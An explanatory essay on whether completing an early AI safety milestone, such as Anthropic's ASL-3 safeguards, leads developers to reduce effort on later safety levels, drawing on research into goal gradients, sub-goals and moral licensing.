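# Does clearing an early safety milestone reduce effort on later, harder safety work?

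## The question, and what counts as easing off

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have organised part of their safety work in stages. A company decides in advance which protections a model of a given ability would need, builds them, and then starts on the next stage, which covers stronger models. The later stage usually requires more, and the company has usually described it in less detail. Anyone who relies on this arrangement has reason to ask whether completing one stage leads a company to put less effort into the next.

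Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is one example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the last. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined on purpose, because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. So in the summer of 2025, the company had finished a demanding and clearly described set of safeguards, and the harder work that came next was still mostly undefined.

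A safety milestone is a defined safety step that a developer can point to as complete. A developer eases off when it reduces effort on later safety work because it completed an earlier milestone, not merely after completing it.

### How an if-then commitment works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding to the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI testing nonprofit METR. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for releasing a model, but only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

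Governments have taken up the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so they always have a next level, at least on paper.

Most frameworks work through if-then commitments, which are promises to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

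In that example, a model reaches the threshold when its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. As rough figures, Karnofsky suggested a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

The developer then has to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. An ideal test would give such people basic equipment and the model, give a second group the equipment alone, and compare how often each group succeeds. Nobody can run this test, because success would mean building a working weapon. Developers instead mostly run tests that are much easier than the real task, such as sets of biology and chemistry questions. If a model does badly on these, the developer can reasonably conclude that it is no substitute for an expert adviser. If the model does well, the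 developer learns much less, because answering questions doesn't show that it can guide someone through months of laboratory work. Some frameworks therefore include a buffer, which means that the developer strengthens its safeguards once the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

Two sets of safeguards follow. One keeps users from getting the dangerous advice from the model, for instance by training it to refuse or by monitoring requests. The other keeps thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the refusals. A red team, a group assigned to break the safeguards, certifies them only if it fails to do so.

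The last step is to decide whether the developer may release the model or train it further, given the safeguards now in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, treats this decision as a separate threshold. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer waits until they are. In a voluntary framework, the same company writes the threshold, interprets the tests and makes the decision. Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer may carry on if a rival that is not keeping to such commitments is close to building something more capable.

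### Why the next level is usually harder

Developers design the higher levels around stronger adversaries. In the 2025 version of its policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic set one threshold at models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The next threshold concerned models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. A filter that stops an amateur may not stop a government laboratory, and the same is true of the security protecting the model's weights. RAND, a research organisation, calls a security standard meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic cited that judgement when it argued that one company might be unable to meet its own higher levels alone.

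The tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high either, and by the time a slow laboratory trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

Anthropic has stopped listing specific controls for future levels. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ASL refers only to safeguards the company maintains for existing models. For higher thresholds, the company recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. A developer can complete a list of controls, but whether its argument is strong enough depends on who judges it, so the next milestone is harder to recognise as well as harder to reach.

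### Three kinds of milestone

The steps that developers report as complete differ greatly in how much work lies behind them.

*Passing an evaluation* can mean that a model stayed below a capability threshold, or that its safeguards held up against a red team. A model may stay below the threshold without any protective work, and the result applies only to that model; the next one may cross the threshold. If-then commitments let a developer postpone stronger safeguards after such a result, partly to spare harmless models from burdensome protections. A developer that postpones them is following its own rule, so it counts as easing off only if it also reduces its effort on work that the result gave no reason to postpone, such as improving the tests or preparing defences for the next generation of models.

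*Putting safeguards in place* takes much more work. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on its policy, describes that work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff had to fit filters into live products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and make sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same filters. Such work leaves behind people, tools and habits that could help with the next level. But once the safeguards are in place, their absence can no longer hold up a launch, which removes one source of pressure, although they still need upkeep because attackers adapt.

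*Publishing a framework* means completing a document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and a company could in principle keep that promise without changing how it protects its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that outside checks on whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audit exists. A company may still gain credit with governments and customers for publishing a framework long before anyone can tell whether it works.

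### The comparison that the claim needs

A developer eases off if reaching a safety milestone causes it to put less effort into later safety work than it would have over the same months had it not reached the milestone. Nobody can observe how much effort the developer would have made without the milestone.

Comparing effort before and after the milestone can mislead in both directions. Suppose a developer has 60 people working on security for the next level before the milestone and 45 a year after it. If a rival's launch would have pulled 15 people onto product work anyway, the milestone caused none of the fall. If the team had instead grown from 60 to 70, but would have grown to 100 without the milestone, that would count as easing off even though headcount rose.

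The count also has to exclude work on the completed level. Engineers stop building a filter once it is finished, and that isn't a sign of easing off.

The comparison is trickiest for evaluations, because "had it not passed" can mean that the developer failed the test or that it had not yet run it. A developer that fails must build safeguards, so it will almost certainly do more safety work than one that passes. Because the rule creates that difference, it isn't evidence that the developer that passed eased off. Testing for easing off would require comparing a developer that passed with a similar one that had not yet run the test.

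Psychologists get around the missing comparison with random assignment. They lead a random half of their participants to believe that they have completed some step, and then see whether the two halves behave differently. Nobody can hand out milestones to AI developers at random, and no study has measured the effect directly in one. Weaker checks remain:

- If effort began to fall before the milestone, the milestone probably did not start the fall.
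- If several developers reached similar milestones at different times and each slowed soon afterwards, the case for easing off gets stronger.
- If unrelated safety work at the same company slowed just as much, something broader, such as competition, is the likelier cause.

With a dozen frameworks to study, and far fewer completed levels of safeguards, even a good match would leave room for doubt.

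### Less work, different work and weaker promises

A fall in effort means that a company gives fewer people, less money or less computing power to later safety work. Outsiders can easily confuse this with two other changes. The company may keep its total safety resources steady but move them towards work that is easier to finish or display, or it may promise less about the future while its present work continues unchanged.

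A shift of effort away from a harder project counts as easing off only if an earlier success caused it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security by four and a half months and moved the resources to broader security improvements. The company judged that the broader work would bring greater safety benefits, and it may well have been right. Nothing in its explanation suggests that an earlier success caused the shift.

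Promises are easier to track, since anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but they are a poor measure of work. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept its existing safeguards and weakened its commitment to stronger ones, as Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That change alone is little evidence of how many people were working on stronger safeguards before or after it. Work can also continue without a public promise. In March 2026 Anthropic completed an internal report on its data retention policies, then decided against a public follow-up goal because it was already undertaking a major project on the subject. Counting only public goals would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had dropped the subject.

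### Why success might slow a developer down, or speed it up

Much of the evidence on the possible causes comes from experiments on people, and researchers report it as effect sizes. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups (the standard deviation); by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies of the same question into one average, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. That average can be biased if journals publish mainly the studies that found an effect.

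Five main mechanisms could explain why clearing an early milestone would reduce later effort. People who reach a sub-goal on the way to a larger goal may relax because they feel they have already made progress. In moral licensing, people behave less well after a good act because they feel it has earned them some leeway. In risk compensation, people take more risk because a protective measure makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer. For example, a developer with good filters might release a more dangerous model. A pass mark, a fixed level of performance that earns a reward or avoids a penalty, gives an organisation no reason to go beyond it. Finally, managers and the outsiders who monitor them may take a certificate or a clean inspection as a sign that they can turn their attention elsewhere.

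Early success could also increase later effort. Psychologists call it moral consistency when one good act makes further good acts more likely, and an organisation that has built one level of safeguards already has staff and routines for starting on the next. Karnofsky thought the ASL-3 work had built abilities at Anthropic that would be useful against later kinds of misuse. But in the same account, Anthropic had reached ASL-3 with an urgency and focus that it no longer had when it turned to preparing for ASL-4.

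## How reaching a sub-goal changes later effort

People often work harder as they approach a goal and slow down once they have reached it. In the 1930s, the psychologist Clark Hull timed rats on a straight runway and found that they ran faster as they got closer to the food, an effect he called the goal gradient. If people treat each stage of a long project as a separate goal, their effort should rise towards the end of each stage and drop at the start of the next.

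### The slowdown after a reward

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) studied purchases at a university café that gave customers a free coffee after ten purchases. The researchers used numbered stamps on the loyalty cards to work out when each purchase took place. On the 949 completed cards, the time between purchases fell by about 20 percent, or 0.7 days, from the first interval to the last.

The researchers then followed 110 customers who completed one card and started another. By their estimate, the gap between purchases fell from 3.2 days to 2.1 over the first card, rose to 3.1 days at the start of the second, and then fell again. A growing coffee habit can't explain this, because it would have carried over to the second card. Another 42 customers were paid a flat amount to carry a card that earned no free coffee, and they bought coffee less often as the card filled up. Columbia Business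 School's summary of the research reports the same drop and recovery in effort among people who rated songs online for reward certificates.

The café figures also show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Customers' rate of buying fell by about a third between the end of the first card and the start of the second. But they began both cards at almost exactly the same pace, so most of the fall was the loss of the speed they had gained as they neared the free coffee. An AI developer that hurries to finish its safeguards before a launch will probably slow down afterwards too, so it would be fairer to compare its effort on the new level with its effort when it started on the old one. However, this comparison leaves out customers who took their free coffee and never started another card, and stopping like this would be the most worrying response in a safety programme. Kivetz and colleagues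 did find that the customers who sped up most on their first card were more likely to come back, and did so sooner.

Nunes and Drèze (2010), in *Recurring Goals and Learning*, found that customers slow down only partly after earning a reward. In data from a frequent-flyer programme, travellers who had earned elite status began the next year flying more often. Nunes and Drèze attribute this to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires. Someone who has earned a reward once expects to manage it again, and so tries harder. The airline data alone don't establish this, since people who earn status may have jobs that involve more travel. But in a laboratory game about spotting lies, participants who had reached a set goal felt more capable, even after the researchers controlled for how well they had played.

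A slowdown after each stage and a lasting gain from completing it can happen together. Brown and Lahey, in *Small Victories*, capture this in a simple model of a task divided into parts. Leaving aside chance and the general effects of practice and fatigue, the time a person needs for one item is:

time per item = personal baseline + h(items left in the current part) + v(parts already completed)

The term *h* is larger when more items remain in a part, so people start each part slowly and speed up near its end. The term *v* shrinks with each completed part, so finishing a part speeds up all later work. In an invented example, a typist takes 10 seconds per item at the start of the first part and 8 at its end, then 9.5 at the start of the second and 7.5 at its end. The typist slows down when the second part begins but still completes it faster than the first.

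Brown and Lahey tested the model by giving people 30 minutes to retype 150 strings of characters, arranged in five columns. Participants sped up near the end of each column and slowed at the start of the next, as the goal gradient predicts. But those given progressively longer columns worked faster overall than those given equal or progressively shorter ones. In the model, this happens because short early columns bring quick successes, which help with all later work. On this evidence, the gain from completing parts outweighed the slowdown between them.

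Safety levels are similar in that each one requires more than the last. But a developer moving up a level may need methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas retyping takes the same skill throughout.

Some experiments don't show a goal gradient. In a laboratory study of mental effort, *Make or break*, participants slowed down as they neared a minimum goal, and were faster and more accurate after reaching it than before.

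### Progress or commitment

People can take the same achievement in two ways. Someone who has put money into savings this month may think "I'm ahead, so I can afford a weekend away", or "I'm serious about buying a house". Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar argued in 2005 that the difference matters. When people see a completed step as progress towards a goal, they feel free to turn to something else, and when they see it as a sign of their commitment, they keep going. (Moral licensing, by contrast, doesn't depend on how much of the task remains.)

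A developer that has put ASL-3 safeguards in place could conclude that it has dealt with the immediate danger, or that it is a company that does what its policy requires. Both would be true, but on Fishbach and Dhar's account the first would reduce later effort and the second would increase it. An outsider therefore can't tell from the milestone alone whether effort will rise or fall. Knowing how managers described the milestone to their staff would help, but outsiders rarely learn this.

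Whether people think the task is over also matters. *Responses to Success* reports two studies, one with imagined situations and one with a real task, in which people who had just done well were less inclined to enjoy themselves if the task was still in progress than if it was complete. A team that treats ASL-3 as one stage of a longer job might therefore be less likely to relax than one that treats it as a finished project, although neither study involved a task as long as a safety programme.

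Effort also depends on whether people count what they have done or what is left. Kellogg Insight's *Mastering Motivation* describes a donation experiment in which participants who heard that a charity was close to its fundraising goal gave more than those who heard that it was just starting or halfway there. Participants who heard only how much the charity had already collected gave most when the collection was just beginning. If safety staff respond in the same way, they will lose motivation as a list of completed safeguards grows, but gain it as a list of missing safeguards shrinks. A company can only keep a list of missing safeguards if it has written down what the next level requires.

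Maintaining a level of performance is another kind of goal. Antonios Stamatogiannakis and colleagues found that people expect this to be harder than improving slightly. In one experiment, a maintenance goal also seemed to make people think the current level was good enough, which hurt performance among those who had been aiming high. Anthropic's ASLs, which now cover only existing models, have become maintenance goals. The effect on staff may depend on whether the company treats these levels or its aims for stronger models as its main target.

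### What happens when people divide a large goal

Dividing a large goal into smaller ones usually helps people a little. Rai, Sharif and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test, *A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering*, with Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Every volunteer promises to volunteer 200 hours within a year, but fewer than 5 percent of those who had been there at least a year had kept the promise.

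The researchers randomly assigned 9,108 volunteers to three versions of a series of emails, all of which mentioned the 200 hours. The first version suggested volunteering "some hours every week", the second four hours every week, and the third eight hours every two weeks. Over the 12 weeks of emails, both specific versions raised volunteering by roughly 8 to 9 percent, or about four minutes per person per week. The effect sizes were 0.034 and 0.053, far below the usual threshold for a small effect. The benefit of the two-week version lasted longer after the emails stopped.

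This experiment is good evidence that setting sub-goals helps, but weaker evidence about the effect of reaching them. Volunteers who received the vague message averaged about 45 minutes a week, so an extra four minutes left the typical volunteer far short of four hours. Many of those who responded to the sub-goal probably never met it. The emails may have worked by making the task feel manageable and urgent, as people in a pilot survey predicted. A safety milestone could help in the same way before anyone reaches it, but the experiment doesn't show how reaching it would affect later effort.

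Smaller units also make people more willing to commit. Rai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about four times as many people signed up for a savings plan described as $5 a day as for one described as $150 a month. Staged safety frameworks may similarly have been easier for developers to adopt than a single promise covering every future model.

Sub-goals seem to matter most at the beginning. *Focus on Small Steps First, Then Shift to the Larger Goal* (Lee, 2017), written for Stanford's business school, describes several experiments on the timing of sub-goals by Szu-chi Huang, Liyin Jin and Ying Zhang. In one, workers earned points over eight days by uploading details of books they found in local shops. One group had an overall goal of 80 points, another had a goal of 10 points a day, and a third had the daily goal for four days and then the overall goal.

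| Goal | Books uploaded | Workers who reached 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal throughout | 1,268 | 33.8% |
| Daily sub-goals throughout | 1,392 | 39.1% |
| Sub-goals first, then the overall goal | 1,906 | 57.1% |

The workers who had daily sub-goals throughout uploaded a little less each day. Those who switched to the overall goal after four days showed the same decline until the switch, then became much more active. Huang's explanation is that people who are just starting need to believe they can finish, and completing a sub-goal reassures them. Later they take finishing for granted and need a reminder of why the work is worth doing.

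One well-known piece of evidence for intermediate targets is no longer reliable. In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people who proofread three documents did far better with a separate deadline for each than with a single deadline at the end. Hyndman and Bisin repeated the experiment in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (2025) and found that the deadlines made almost no difference. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson examined the original data file. The reported effect size was 2.5, larger than the difference in height between men and women. In the single-deadline group, 18 of the 20 participants had made exactly the same number of corrections as another participant on all three documents. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made it up, and the journal retracted the paper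 in September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Rai and colleagues had cited the 2002 paper as one reason to expect sub-goals to work, but their own result doesn't depend on it.

### Known and unknown distances

Both the speeding up and the slowdown depend on people knowing roughly how far they have to go. Kivetz and colleagues argue that people respond to the share of the distance that remains, which they write as:

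remaining distance = (r − n) / r

Here *r* is the total number of steps the person thinks the goal requires, and *n* is the number already taken. The remaining distance is 1 at the start and 0 at the goal.

An experiment tested this by changing *r* while leaving the real work the same. Some customers received a card with ten empty spaces, and others received a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but under the formula the second group started at a distance of 10/12, or about 0.83, instead of 1. The second group finished faster. This is called the endowed progress effect: people try harder when they believe they have a head start, even one that doesn't reduce the work. For safety work, this suggests that counting easy early steps as progress could motivate the people doing the harder steps, as long as everyone keeps the final goal in view.

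Amir and Ariely argued in *Resting on Laurels* (2008) that progress markers help people who are unsure how far away the goal is, but can make people complacent when they already know. People who are unsure learn something useful from a marker, while those who know the distance learn nothing new and may treat it as a place to stop. Rai and colleagues count the paper among several laboratory studies in which sub-goals backfired, though they also cite a theory that people's attention returns to the overall goal over time. The distinction is plausible, but it needs support from other researchers before anyone relies on it heavily, because two of Ariely's other papers have been retracted after doubts about their data.

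AI safety as a whole resembles the uncertain case. Nobody knows how many levels of safeguards developers will need between current models and the most capable ones they will build, or whether the later levels are achievable. If the distinction holds, completing an early level should help more than it harms, because it shows that at least part of the work is possible. The work within a single level can be much more certain. By early 2025, Anthropic's staff had a fairly clear description of what ASL-3 required, so they could tell how close they were to finishing and work faster as they got closer.

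When Anthropic finished one level, it had left the next largely undefined. Kivetz's café customers, by contrast, received a new card with the same ten spaces, and Brown and Lahey's typists could see the next column. Without a known *r*, nobody can say how much of the distance remains, so the goal gradient is no reason to expect effort to climb again. Anthropic's loss of urgency over ASL-4 would fit this, but the lack of a defined next level would then be as much a cause as the completion of the last one. If so, a developer could avoid much of the slowdown by defining the next level before it finishes the current one.

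### Hard goals and hopeless ones

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, found that people put in more effort when their goals are specific and difficult than when they are easy or vague. People adjust their effort to what a goal demands, so they put little into an easy one. But if they believe that no amount of effort would be enough, they have little reason to stay committed to the goal.

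Completing a sub-goal can increase later effort by making people more confident in their ability, but only if the sub-goal was a real test. Nunes and Drèze asked people to imagine loyalty schemes that paid out at different intervals. Moving the reward from every $1,000 of spending to every $500 made people more confident and more willing to continue. Moving it to every $100 put them off, apparently because success was too easy to be meaningful. By this reasoning, a developer would gain little confidence from publishing a framework or testing a model that was never likely to be dangerous. It should gain more from putting demanding safeguards into working products.

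Rai and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who missed an assigned proofreading goal later performed worse than people who had never had one. Sharif and Shu (2021) found that missing an early sub-goal can make people less committed to the larger goal or lead them to give it up. They reduced the harm by building in slack, which they call an emergency reserve. For example, a person might aim to exercise seven days a week, with two days they can skip if they have to. After a failure, people with a reserve felt they had made more progress and were more likely to carry on.

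Effort may fall after a safety milestone because the developer relaxed after succeeding, or because it looked at the next level and concluded that it couldn't get there. Only the first counts as easing off. The two can look the same from outside, since developers often study the next level closely only once they have finished the current one. Timing may help to tell them apart. If effort falls as soon as the safeguards are in place, before anyone has worked out what the next level involves, discouragement is an unlikely cause. Success is a less likely cause if effort falls only after staff report that the next level is out of reach. If discouragement is the cause, a developer that reads the same report without having completed anything should slow down too.

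The remedies also differ. A developer that has relaxed might need a harder target or a reminder of the overall goal. One that has lost hope would do better with an intermediate step it can complete, and a harder target would make things worse.

### From people to organisations

Every experiment described so far measured individuals, including the Crisis Text Line study, which took place inside an organisation but counted the minutes each volunteer gave. Most of the tasks were short and repetitive, and the next goal was usually the same as the last. But a safety team that finishes one level faces a new and harder problem that may take years.

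Any similar pattern in a company has to come from its people and how they divide the work, because a company doesn't itself feel satisfied or tired. Engineers who have worked long hours to meet a launch date may well slow down afterwards, as the café customers did, and a team that has built one difficult system may be more confident about the next. Both effects should be weaker in a large company, where many of the people who work on the next level will not have worked on the last.

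Managers can also change effort much more than any of these experiments did. A typist who finishes a column slows down for a few items, but a manager who decides that a safety project is complete can move the whole team to another product the same week, including the people who would have started on the next level. A success can also increase later effort if it persuades the company's leaders to give the team more money and staff. Either decision may be unrelated to how motivated the team feels.

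Unlike most individuals, a company can also give the next level its own budget and staff before the current level is finished, so that work on it continues whatever the first team does. A developer's staffing and budget decisions in the months after a milestone would therefore be better evidence of whether it has eased off than any prediction from the café experiment.

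## Moral licensing: does a good act excuse a worse one?

Moral licensing is a different reason to expect less effort on later safety work. After finishing a demanding set of safeguards, staff at an AI developer might feel that nobody could fairly call them careless if they did less for a while, even if they knew exactly how much work remained. Dozens of small experiments published after 2001 seemed to show that people behave this way. Larger experiments have mostly failed to find the effect, and some have instead found moral consistency, in which one good act makes another more likely.

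### The hiring experiments

The research began with *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), which reports three experiments with Princeton students. In one, 132 students chose among five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the strongest. For some students, this applicant's photograph showed a white woman or a Black man, and for others it showed a white man. The other four applicants were always white men.

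The students then read about a second job in a setting that seemed hostile to women or to Black people. In one version, the job involved negotiating with foremen on building sites. In the other, it was in a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. Students rated whether the job suited one group better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "no preference". Those whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white person for the second job, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 for the others.

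The first choice showed little about the students' attitudes, because anyone who wanted a good employee would have picked the same person. Monin and Miller compared it to tokenism, in which an organisation points to a few minority hires as proof that it is fair. If a gesture that takes so little effort is enough, publishing a safety framework might license later neglect as easily as months of work on safeguards would.

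In another of the experiments, some students accepted or rejected blatantly sexist statements about "most women", while others judged milder versions about "some women". Men who saw the blatant statements, and so rejected more of them, later favoured a man more strongly for the building-site job. Women showed no such difference. To test whether merely reading sexist statements had caused the change, Monin and Miller asked 39 other men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. The effect disappeared, so licensing apparently depended on the men taking a position on the statements.

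### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two explanations for moral licensing. One is that people earn *moral credits* by behaving well and spend them by behaving badly. The other is that good acts give people *moral credentials*, a record that changes how they and others interpret the next act. Suppose a manager who has hired several women then picks a man over an equally qualified woman. In the credits explanation, the manager senses that the choice is a little unfair but feels entitled to make it because of the earlier hires. In the credentials explanation, the choice doesn't seem unfair, because a manager with that record presumably had a good reason.

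Moral credits could excuse an act that everyone recognises as bad, but they would eventually run out. Moral credentials aren't used up in this way, but they only work when the act has a possible innocent explanation. A safety team's manager relying on credits might think that the team has earned a break, even if postponing the next level of safeguards is slightly risky. A manager relying on credentials would think that such a careful team must be right to postpone. Colleagues would find the second argument harder to challenge because nobody would feel they had done anything wrong.

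Monin and Miller favoured the credentials explanation. They stressed that a good record removes a worry that was holding people back but doesn't make them want to behave worse, so licensing requires a temptation that is already there.

Their experiments didn't test this explanation directly. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023) contains the expert reviews of a plan to repeat the hiring experiment. One reviewer, Ethan Meyers, objected that the original had measured only the later choice, not whether a good record changed how people interpreted it.

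### Why the early studies were too small

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015), the first meta-analysis on the subject, combined 91 comparisons covering 7,397 people and found a modest average effect size of 0.31. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results.

A rule of thumb shows how many people a study needs in each of two groups to detect an effect of size *d*:

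n ≈ 16 / d²

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each group. (The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance.) An effect of 0.31 requires about 167 people per group, and an effect of 0.18 about 494.

The comparisons that Blanken and colleagues collected averaged 81 people, or about 40 per group. A study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.63 or larger, twice the average they found. When small studies produce a significant result, they usually exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance.

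In an influential 2009 paper by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, participants wrote a story about themselves using positive words, such as "generous", or neutral ones. Those who used the positive words offered less to charity, with an effect size of 0.62. However, each group had only 14 to 17 people, and the data were compatible with effect sizes from −0.11 to 1.35, a range that includes no effect.

Irene Blanken and colleagues repeated this work in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), with 105 and 150 students in the Netherlands and then 940 Americans online. They used the charity task and a second task in which participants imagined running a factory. Manufacturers in the story had agreed to run costly pollution filters 60 percent of the time, and participants said how often they would run theirs. This choice is much closer to a voluntary safety commitment than a hiring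 decision is. None of the three attempts found licensing on either task. The average effect across these attempts and the two original studies was 0.07, with a range from −0.20 to 0.35. About half the participants had not written about their own traits as instructed, but excluding them didn't produce a licensing effect either.

### Correcting for missing studies

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to estimate what the average would have been without the preference for positive results. They corrected errors in the data from a later meta-analysis and removed results that counted the same participants twice. That left 76 effect sizes with an average of 0.27. They then adjusted this average in two ways.

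One method compares each study's effect with its standard error, a measure of imprecision that is larger in smaller studies. It fits a line through the results:

effect = a + b × standard error

If journals have left out small studies with weak results, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones, and *b* will be positive. The intercept *a*, the line's value at a standard error of zero, estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find. Kuper and Bott estimated *a* at −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

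The other method, a selection model, estimates how often studies without a significant result get published and finds the average effect that best explains the published record. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first estimate might be too low and the second too high. A replication of the sexist-statements experiment with 3,134 participants across many laboratories had found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

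Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found another problem with the early meta-analyses, which had generally included only experiments, or parts of experiments, in which the researchers had predicted licensing. Researchers who study how one good act leads to another rarely describe their work as licensing research, so the early averages left their results out.

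Ferguson and colleagues gathered 217 effect sizes, regardless of what the researchers had predicted. Good acts reliably led to licensing in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25, but not in studies that measured good behaviour, such as giving to charity. Putting less effort into later safety work is a reduction in good behaviour, so this finding weakens the case that licensing causes it.

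Consistency was reliable in one kind of study, with an effect of 0.44. In these "foot-in-the-door" experiments, researchers ask people for a small favour and then a larger one. For example, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were later more likely to sign up to give blood. Safety frameworks could work the same way if a government or customer that has secured a modest commitment then asks for a stronger one. But the experiments depend on someone making the second request, and a developer that finishes a safety level may not receive one.

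### An audit of the whole field

Failed replications of a few famous studies don't show whether the rest of the field is sound. To test this, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random sample of experiments. From 224 articles, they identified about 110 experiments they could run online. Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one, with two and a half times as many participants as the original. The students fixed their methods and analyses in advance, and each had a partner who checked the work. The final comparison covered 25 findings because some experiments tested more than one.

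| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8 percent represents two findings, one of which narrowly missed statistical significance. The clearer finding concerned people who reported their income dishonestly. The five replications that found consistency involved environmental behaviour and charitable giving.

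The audit can't rule out a small licensing effect, even though 72 percent of the replications found no clear effect. A replication with 100 people per group would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. But if licensing of that size occurred in all the situations studied, replications would almost never find a clear effect in the opposite direction, and five of the 25 did. So in some situations, a good act probably makes people behave better afterwards.

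In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the hiring experiment online with 932 Americans and also found no consistent licensing. The effect was close to zero when the second choice concerned ethnicity. When it concerned gender, people who had first had the chance to choose a woman became *less* inclined to favour a man, with an effect between 0.38 and 0.50. If attitudes to hiring have changed since 2001, that could explain the difference, but the original result still wouldn't describe people in general.

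### When other people are watching

The audit and the hiring replication both took place online, where participants usually answer alone, which may have hidden an effect that depends on an audience. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared them by whether anyone could see what participants did. The average effect was 0.65 when someone was watching and 0.13 when nobody was. Correcting for publication bias lowered these figures to 0.51 and −0.01.

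Rotella and colleagues explain this by arguing that people who have shown an observer that they are good can then behave slightly less well without losing their good reputation, because keeping a reputation takes less effort than building one. The researchers also tested whether licensing was stronger when the later act was morally ambiguous, as the credentials explanation implies, and found no evidence that it was.

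The figure for observed participants rests on only 11 results from 546 people, and the comparison is between different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Monin and Miller's third experiment, however, suggests that people also license themselves in their own eyes. Some students who had picked a Black applicant then gave their second answer to a new experimenter who didn't know about the first choice. They leaned towards a white police officer about as strongly as students who had dealt with the same experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9, against 4.2 for those without credentials). But the experiment had 30 students in three groups, so it could reliably detect only enormous effects and can't settle the question.

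If reputation is the main cause, licensing should be more likely after a public announcement than after a milestone that only staff know about. It should also affect later choices that outsiders can see, such as postponing a promised safeguard or weakening a commitment, because a good reputation softens criticism of them. A company that quietly moves engineers off a safety project needs that protection less. Licensing might therefore weaken a developer's public commitments before it reduces the developer's safety work.

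Experiments on disclosure offer a closer parallel to publishing a safety framework. In research by Daylian Cain and colleagues, advisers disclosed a conflict of interest to the people they advised. Blanken and colleagues counted this disclosure as a good act that might license biased advice. In a 2005 study of 43 people, advisers who had disclosed gave worse advice, with an effect of 0.58. In 2010, a comparison with 348 people found an effect of −0.15, in the opposite direction, and two smaller ones found 0.04 and 0.40. Disclosure sometimes led to worse advice, but the largest comparison does not suggest that it generally does.

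People can also deliberately time an announcement to come before a questionable act. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who were told to expect a task that might make them look racist made more effort to show that they weren't. A company could similarly announce a safety milestone shortly before an unpopular product launch. If its managers had already decided to cut safety work, the date of that decision would matter more than the date of the announcement.

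### Companies that do good

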